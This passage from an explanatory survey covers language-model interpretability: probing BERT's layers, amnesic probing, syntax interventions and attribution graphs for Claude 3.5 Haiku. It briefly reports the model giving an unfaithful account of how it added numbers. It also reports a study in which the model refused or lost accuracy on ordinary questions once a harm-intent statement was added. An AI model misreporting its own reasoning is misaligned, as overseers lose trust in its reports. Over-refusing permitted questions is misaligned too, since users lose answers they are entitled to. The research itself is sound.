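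If this is true in general, the second half of such a model can't be much of a pipeline, though the first half still could be. In Tenney and colleagues' results for BERT, all eight expected layers fall in the first half of the model, but BERT is too different from Llama for these results to confirm the pattern. The Llama experiments also used few prompts, all mathematical, and did not cover tagging, parsing or any other linguistic task.

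Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems made more use of the deeper layers, whether they compared maths questions of different difficulty or factual questions that require different numbers of steps. Slobodkin and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer contexts have higher expected layers in BERT. The two studies measured different things, since a probe's gains show at which layer information becomes easy to read, while skipping a layer shows how much the rest of the model depends on it.

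Layer numbers also mean different things in different models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers, so researchers should compare where tasks happen by relative depth rather than by layer number.

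*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments that remove layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Which layers seemed important depended on the task, the model and whether the researchers scored the probability of given answers or the text the model wrote.

### From an average to one sentence

On average, entity labels come before semantic roles, but Tenney and colleagues noticed that individual sentences can depart from this order. One of their examples begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat". Their poster shows that by layers 2 to 3, the probes had settled on the semantic role of "Toronto" as the one being beaten. The entity label changed from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role may have helped to correct the label.

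The early label "place" came from a probe that had access to only the first few layers. Toronto is usually a city, so a probe without enough context would probably predict "place" anyway. The later change to "organisation" shows that better evidence had become easy to read by then, but it doesn't show that BERT first treated Toronto as a city and then revised that decision.

An average over sentences can hide cases where the order is reversed. Suppose the entity label settles at layer 2 in three sentences and at layer 10 in a fourth, while the semantic role settles at layer 5 in all four. The averages are 4 and 5, so entities seem to come first, but in the fourth sentence the semantic role settles before the entity label.

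Niu and colleagues tried to measure this variation with a new probe whose attention to layers and words varies by sentence. In the 12-layer BERT, the standard deviation of the most heavily weighted layer ranged from 0.6 layers for the depth of the parse tree to 2.4 for tense. However, part of this variation comes from the probe. On a task that asks whether two neighbouring words have swapped places, retraining the probe on the same BERT model with a different random seed changed the standard deviation from 2.2 layers to 0.8. The method also assumes that the probe's attention weights indicate where the information is, which the dispute over attention in classifiers gives some reason to doubt.

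The layers that encode a given kind of information may also differ between words in a sentence. When the new probe estimated the depth of the parse tree, it attended to prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and to nouns at layer 7.3. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) found a similar pattern without training a probe, by examining the words that BERT would predict for a blank at each layer. The layers that encoded syntax and meaning differed between categories of words, but the results matched the general order from probing studies, which is evidence that the order is not just a product of the probes.

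Niu and colleagues point out that early machine translation researchers wanted engineered pipelines to be flexible too, with each stage passing on as much ambiguity as possible so that later stages could resolve it. The strict version became popular in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its supporters soon described it as a convenient abstraction. The flexible behaviour in the Toronto example would therefore fit some older ideas about language processing quite well. It fits much less well with systems that pass on only their single best guess, which are the ones that leave a simple record to audit.

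The average order can help an auditor decide which layers to examine first, since a probe for coreference will probably need deeper layers than one for parts of speech. But it doesn't show which information BERT used, or in what order, to process a particular sentence. Even in the Toronto example, where the order is visible, the role might not have contributed to the change in the entity label. To find out, the auditor would have to remove the information about the role at layer 3 and see whether the probes still label Toronto as an organisation at layer 7.

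## Whether models use the structure that probes find

Researchers have run the kind of removal experiment needed in the Toronto example, but on parts of speech, dependency labels and a few other grammatical properties. In other experiments, they have swapped one grammatical value for another. Models do use some of the grammar that probes can detect. But the first removal method did so much damage that its results were hard to interpret, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar.

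### Readable but unused

Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are", and its hidden state just before the verb consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second gives the same information about the nearest noun. The output layer computes the score for "are" by adding 2 times the first number and 0 times the second.

| Start of the sentence | First number | Second number | Score for "are" |
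|---|---|---|---|
| The key | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The keys | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The key to the cabinets | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A probe could detect from the second number, with perfect accuracy, whether the nearest noun is plural, but setting that number to zero would change none of the scores. The second number would still correlate with the model's choice of verb, because in ordinary text the nearest noun is often the subject. Someone who saw only the probe's accuracy and this correlation could easily conclude that the model relies on the nearest noun to choose the verb.

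Real models can also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites Ravichander and colleagues for this finding.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses a property to predict words, removing the property should make its predictions worse. They tested this on the 12-layer BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers:

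1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the final hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how many words it gets right.

To remove a direction w, a vector of length 1, they subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

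h′ = h − (w · h) w

If h is (3, 2) and w is (1, 0), removing the direction w from h leaves (0, 2). A probe has one direction for each label, so each round removes 41 directions for the 41 dependency labels. The whole procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

Any change to a hidden state might harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, because the words were visible in the input and BERT only had to reproduce them.

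| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

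Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, parts of speech and entities matter for predicting words but that phrase boundaries do not, even though a probe can identify them accurately. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe identified a property and how much removing it affected word prediction (p = 0.871), but six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

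The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the end of the network. BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues masked each word, so that BERT had to infer it from the context, and removed properties from one layer at a time. Removing phrase boundaries harmed its predictions most in the middle layers.

BERT's mistakes are better evidence that it uses parts of speech than its overall scores are. With the words masked, removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Random removal lowered accuracy on conjunctions only to 72.9% and had little effect on determiners. Without the part-of-speech information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and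 "final". We would expect a model that had lost this information to make such mistakes, like confusing a conjunction with a verb. Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 with the information and 3,982 without it.

### How much of the damage is specific?

The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks. Removing the labels lowered word accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. If 738 directions are random and don't overlap, removing them from a vector of 768 numbers leaves on average 30/768, or about 4%, of its squared length. A word-prediction layer trained on complete vectors will do badly with what is left, whatever the missing directions encoded.

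With the words masked, INLP removed 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the 768 that exist, which was possible because some overlapped. Word accuracy was then 4.67% whether the directions were removed by INLP or at random. In the first experiment, removing directions for broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, and random removal accounted for only about 4 of those.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether INLP had removed unrelated information. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for five of the six properties but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had evidently removed other information along with the dependency labels. Some of the recovery may be due to the retraining rather than the labels.

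### The rerun with smaller removals

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove only one direction per label. Mean projection averages the hidden states of words with a given label, subtracts the average for other words, and removes the resulting direction. LEACE is more elaborate and provably prevents any linear probe from reading the property afterwards.

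The next table gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after random removal. The words were visible, and accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency labels | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, rerun | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
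| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the INLP rerun, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the original evidence that BERT uses detailed parts of speech didn't replicate with the original method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance factors such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds INLP needs. Their rerun removed 765 directions for detailed parts of speech, compared with 585 in the original.

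The smaller removals support the original conclusion much better than INLP did. Removing 41, 45 or 12 targeted directions clearly affected BERT, while removing as many random ones hardly did. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to more than 96% for all three properties.

The size of the effects did change. Removing dependency labels now reduces performance by 15 points with mean projection or 7 with LEACE, instead of 87. This drop is also smaller than the one from removing detailed parts of speech, whereas in the original experiment it was larger. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking properties by these drops, since INLP removed a different amount for each property.

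Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't retest entities or phrase boundaries because the data were not available. The finding on phrase boundaries probably doesn't depend on the method, since INLP removed more directions than mean projection would have and still did no harm. The 11-point loss for entities is less certain. The new results also come from a single run. Every method here removes only what a linear probe can read, so a property stored in a more complicated form could survive.

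### Why deleting one direction proves little

Many probing studies delete only the direction that their probe uses. They conclude that the model needs the probed property if performance drops sharply, and that it doesn't if performance stays the same. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because deleting one direction usually leaves the property in the hidden state.

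Suppose a model stores a property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on h′ can read the second copy perfectly. If the rest of the model uses the first copy, its accuracy will collapse even though h′ still contains y. If it uses the second, its accuracy will stay the same even though it depends on y. Training a new probe on the altered hidden states and checking whether it succeeds is enough to detect the problem.

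Jiang ran this check on small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models (a newer kind of sequence model) trained on artificial tasks. The models had to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, combine a series of permutations, or count how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs.

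The models needed the property on the first two tasks, even though deleting one direction lowered their accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 of the 128 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of task and model, this removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting equally many random directions removed no more than 4%.

INLP can do too much damage here as well. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions removed 31–64% of the models' accuracy above chance. Jiang therefore compared the methods at 32 directions, where targeted deletion removed 83% of the transformer's accuracy above chance and random deletion removed 4%.

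One run of a Mamba model on the odd-or-even task was an exception. INLP had to remove only 23 directions to reduce a new probe's accuracy to chance, but the model still solved the task. It may have stored the answer in a form that no linear probe can read, so even a successful removal doesn't always show that a model can do without a property.

Amnesic probing largely avoids Jiang's objection, because it keeps training new probes until they fail. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also trained new probes after each kind of removal, which did little better than guessing the most common label. But a property can return in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the layers above lost only 6–13 points of accuracy. The argument about the two copies applies to any property, although Jiang's experiments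 do not involve natural-language grammar.

### Comparing 32 models

If models rely on the syntax that probes recover, we might expect those with more accurate parse trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical accuracy with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as these:

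- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, a version of it that can only rotate and rescale the hidden states, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on. They scored the first two by UUAS and the third by the share of words it linked correctly.

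Models with generally better hidden states might do well on both the probes and BLiMP without using a parse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe unrelated to syntax. It predicted the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which don't depend on context, and compared only words with the same part of speech.

They then fitted a straight line to predict each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score. The slope is how many points BLiMP accuracy is expected to change for each extra point of probe score. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line explains, and it can fall below zero when the line explains nothing.

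| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Word it depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

None of the syntax probes significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy, and the structural probe did hardly better than the control. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the control on the layers chosen for the third syntax probe, the control did predict BLiMP accuracy significantly (p = 0.031) but weakly.

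They also analysed the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP separately. The first two syntax probes significantly predicted accuracy on only one of them, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (p = 0.009), so a single correlation of this kind is weak evidence that syntax is responsible. The slope was slightly negative for agreement between subjects and verbs, where one would most expect a parse to help.

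Next, they looked at individual sentences. In the example above, the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate", because it identifies the noun that the verb should agree with. For most models, on three of the four difficult test sets, the structural probe's success or failure on the critical link matched the model's success or failure on the pair only 40–60% of the time.

Whether a match rate of 40–60% is low depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds 70% of the links and the model gets 60% of the pairs right, and their successes are unrelated, both would succeed or both would fail 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. A match rate of 40–60% is therefore about what we would expect from two unrelated, moderately difficult tasks.

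Whole-sentence UUAS was not much more informative. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 test sets had at least five models whose parse trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong.

### What a comparison between models can show

Agarwal and colleagues have good evidence that a model's UUAS cannot replace tests of its grammar. They have much less evidence about whether any particular model uses the parse that probes find in it, and they acknowledge that they did not intervene on the models.

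Comparing probe scores with accuracy across models doesn't, on its own, show whether the models use the structure that probes find. If probes recover 80% of the syntactic links in each of three models, and all three use those links to choose verbs, the models could still get 80%, 85% and 90% of sentence pairs right because some handle more irregular verbs correctly. Probe scores would then not predict accuracy, even though removing the links would lower every model's accuracy. Conversely, larger models might have both better parse trees and better grammar because they had more training, without using the trees.

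The sample of 32 models is also fairly small, and many of them already do well on BLiMP. This leaves little variation to explain, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. The sentence-level results are closer to a test of whether a model uses the structure, since they compare a model with itself. But structural probes make many mistakes on long links and on sentences with several nouns, so a missing link may be the probe's error rather than the model's.

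### Swapping a grammatical feature

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a grammatical feature is to change that feature inside the model and see whether the predicted next word changes to match. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this with sentences where a word such as "who" appears far from its usual place. "I know who the man liked" can end there because "who" is the object of "liked", but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him".

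They ran Pythia, an open language model, on both sentences and swapped part of one hidden state for the matching part of the other:

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the hidden state from the sentence with "that", s is the one from the sentence with "who", and a is a direction of length 1. If b is (1, 3), s is (5, 2) and a is (1, 0), the result is (5, 3), so only the part of b along a has changed. Training searches for the direction a that makes the model predict a full stop instead of "him". This method is called distributed alignment search.

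They measured the effect by comparing the odds of the two continuations before and after the swap. If "him" is nine times as likely as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is four times as likely as "him" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 36. The score is the natural logarithm of this factor, about 3.6.

Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six of seven constructions and tested them on the seventh. For example, a direction trained on constructions such as questions and relative clauses might change predictions in "It was the boy that the man liked". In sentences with one clause, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the new construction than on either of two controls. One control used the same continuations but had no displaced word, so the directions were not simply making full stops more likely.

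The transfer was stronger when both constructions involved a person or both involved a thing, although this makes no difference in most theories of the grammar. Directions learned from one-clause sentences had much less effect around the first verb of two-clause sentences, and their effect recovered only towards the second verb.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to four models and fifteen languages. Besides displaced objects, it tested whether verbs agree in number with their subjects ("The man near the cabinet is") and whether pronouns match the gender of a name ("Mary lied because she"). A direction learned in one language changed predictions in others, with a significantly larger effect than in the controls. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar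 grammar.

One control replaced "is" and "are" with "dog" and "give", to check that the direction didn't just favour arbitrary words. Another test used grammatical continuations absent from training, such as "has" and "have". With these, the number directions still worked, but for displaced objects the advantage over the arbitrary words was mostly not significant.

These experiments show that particular directions can control a model's grammar, but they don't show that the model needs those directions. A learned direction may also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, a risk Jiang notes, citing Makelov and colleagues. According to the multilingual study, a direction is also only one part of a mechanism, and studying the other steps requires different tools, such as attribution graphs.

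### Changing whole attention heads

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found that directions learned from one set of sentences in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters generalized poorly to another set with new words and sentence patterns. They therefore relied mainly on activation patching, which copies the entire output of one attention head from one sentence into another. Patching requires no training, so it can't overfit, and its results were consistent across both sets of sentences.

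In all seven constructions with displaced words, the same three heads in the middle layers carried information from words like "who" to the verb. There was no shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question earlier in the sentence. Grammatical phenomena that look alike to a linguist may therefore work differently inside a model.

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, the benchmark on which probe scores had not predicted performance. Accuracy on displaced words improved or, where it was already near its maximum, stayed the same. It also rose for some other phenomena, including agreement between a subject and verb separated by another noun. The heads may help connect distant words in general, and the model clearly uses their output.

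A model could use such features without using a parse tree. For example, it could track whether the subject is plural without storing the link between subject and verb. None of these interventions changed a whole tree. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Tucker and colleagues that came closer, by altering hidden states to erase what a syntax probe had found. This could change the model's behaviour predictably, but the effects were not robust across models or probes.

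## Tracing intermediate steps in current language models

Most of the research above looked for structure that linguists had already defined, such as subjects, dependency links and parts of speech. Language models also recall facts, do arithmetic and write verse, and no treebank lists the intermediate results of those tasks, so researchers have begun to look for the steps of the computation. They have found some clear chains of steps, and can sometimes change a model's answer by changing one step. But their methods satisfactorily explain the model's behavior on only a minority of prompts, and many answers come from several chains at once.

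Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that probing for linguistic information peaked between 2016 and 2019. The Circuits research programme, which began with image models, then proposed describing networks as meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. One reason for the change is that researchers must choose a probe's labels in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, argue that simple tools such as linear probes may be enough to test a hypothesis about a model, but that finding the right hypothesis is often harder. They wanted a method that could find steps nobody had thought to look for.

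### A substitute that people can read

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of active neurons hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward steps. The substitute is made of features, artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognizable thing, such as the state of Texas:

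a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here x_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features. E_ℓ is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second line estimates the output of the feed-forward step at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones, using the learned matrices D. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalizes active features.

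For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest substitute had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active at each token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. A substitute for a smaller 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%. With this substitute in place, the smaller model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

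To study a single prompt, researchers add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the model, and they copy the attention weights from the model's own run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two produce the output in the same way.

### From features to a graph

With attention fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum. The contribution of a source feature s to a later feature t is

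A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activity of the source and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has these inputs (the numbers are invented).

| Source | Activity | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error term | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

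The total is 3.3, and "Texas" accounts for most of it. An attribution graph contains all such contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on every other is

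B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A holds the direct influences, A² holds those that pass through one other node, and so on. Pruning then removes nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. People then read texts in which each remaining feature is active, label it, and group features that play the same role.

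All of this describes the substitute model. To test whether the original works the same way, the researchers strengthen or suppress groups of features in it and compare the results with the graph.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

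In the graph, "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Other connections ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Interventions on the original model supported the two-step route through "Texas".

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
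| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

To make the last change, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones.

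The swap is much better evidence than the suppressions. Damaging a model can easily make it lose the right answer, as the random removals in amnesic probing showed, but damage alone is unlikely to make it name the capital of the state the researchers inserted. The swap is close to correcting a pipeline's record and rerunning the later stages. It also concerns a particular output, so it supports the strongest of the three claims about recovered structure, that the step explains this answer.

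The swap doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original "Austin", because the inserted features may have been strong enough to override the shortcut. Swaps that replaced Texas with a place that was not a US state needed stronger changes.

### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 in stages: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the right answer without any such sequence. Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths that run side by side:

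- A rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- A precise path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The model combines the two to get 95. An auditor who treated the estimate "near 92" as the output of a stage would report an error, even though the final answer is correct.

The features for pairs of final digits work like entries in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs them because a feature's input is a sum of separate effects from the two numbers. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for the first two, it must also be active for at least one of the others. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model has to recognize particular pairs first.

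Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the precise path collapsed, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it keeps the tens digit and takes the ones digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the graph does not predict every result.

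The model uses the same table entries outside arithmetic. The entry for 6 and 9 was active when the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A probe trained on sums would probably not have led anyone to look at journal citations.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The explanation was plausible but unfaithful, since the graph for the same conversation showed the parallel paths again. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process.

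Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every prompt they examined, including the one about Dallas, so the two-step account of that prompt is also a simplification.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they warn that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result therefore doesn't show how often models reason in clear steps.

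Error terms are one cause of failure. They feed into later features but have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. The substitute handles unusual prompts like this poorly, but they may be the ones an investigator cares about most.

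The substitute may also work differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature and measured the effect on others, the graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. A change had similar effects in the model and the substitute one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried an intervention at several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes a test somewhat more likely to succeed.

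Feature labels are another weak point. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled features when they relied only on examples of text. For instance, they had taken the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". Features can also be too narrow. In twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active in all twelve, so a person has to decide which features belong together.

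Researchers have not settled whether trained features are the right units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that a model's own neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed. In their tests on open-weight models, selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

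### Explaining where attention goes

The graphs also take attention weights as given. They show what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph correctly traces this answer to the "B" in the question but doesn't explain how the model chose between the options.

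Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. An attention score compares two hidden states. If each is approximately a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j)

Here u_i is a feature at the position collecting information, v_j is a feature at the position supplying it, a_i and b_j are their activities, and W is the head's matrix for comparing positions. The rest of the score consists of bias and error terms. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, to determine which scores to examine.

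In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features at option B. Error terms hid the inputs to those features, so it remained unclear how the model had computed them.

Another case shows that a model may not use the intermediate steps one would expect. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads responded when the object and the colour matched, and others when they didn't. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the banana's colour to compare it with the colour in the question. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model calculated the answer first.

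This method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at every competing position. Interventions are also difficult because other heads may take over when one stops attending. To stop the model from repeating a name, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3–10% of its heads.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied the approach to a set of 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user intended harm. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. The result is preliminary, but the study tested one explanation on many prompts instead of a single chosen example.

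### Tracing written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so some intermediate steps are in the text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces how these steps depend on each other, using a method called CAGE. Its graphs are called attribution graphs, like Anthropic's, but their nodes are words or sentences in the prompt and the output rather than features inside the model.

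Earlier methods scored how strongly each prompt sentence affected each generated sentence, then added up the scores for the part of the output in question. This left out influence that passes through earlier reasoning. CAGE keeps the scores between generated sentences, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one reasoning step and then an answer.

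| | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the reasoning step | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Direct influence on the answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total influence on the answer | 0.64 | 0.36 | – |

The second prompt sentence has three times as much direct influence on the answer as the first. But the answer depends mostly on the reasoning step, which came mostly from the first sentence. The first sentence's total influence is therefore 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. For longer texts, CAGE calculates these totals as A(I − A)⁻¹, the same sum over paths that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning.

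Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with five methods of the earlier kind on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three datasets that required the models to combine several facts or reason in steps. They measured how well the explanations covered the prompt sentences known to matter, and tested faithfulness with perturbations. CAGE improved the scores by up to 40% on average and by 134% in the best case.

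These gains are relative to methods that ignore the reasoning, so they don't measure how faithful the explanations are in absolute terms. CAGE also inherits any mistakes in the scores it starts from, and it drops evidence that a sentence counted against an answer. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. The output for the Dallas prompt is a single word, so CAGE would give the same result as the older methods and could not reveal the step through Texas.

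### Putting hidden states into words

Reading an attribution graph takes skill. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it takes one to two hours to get an overall picture of a prompt, not counting further tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Several newer tools turn a hidden state directly into words.

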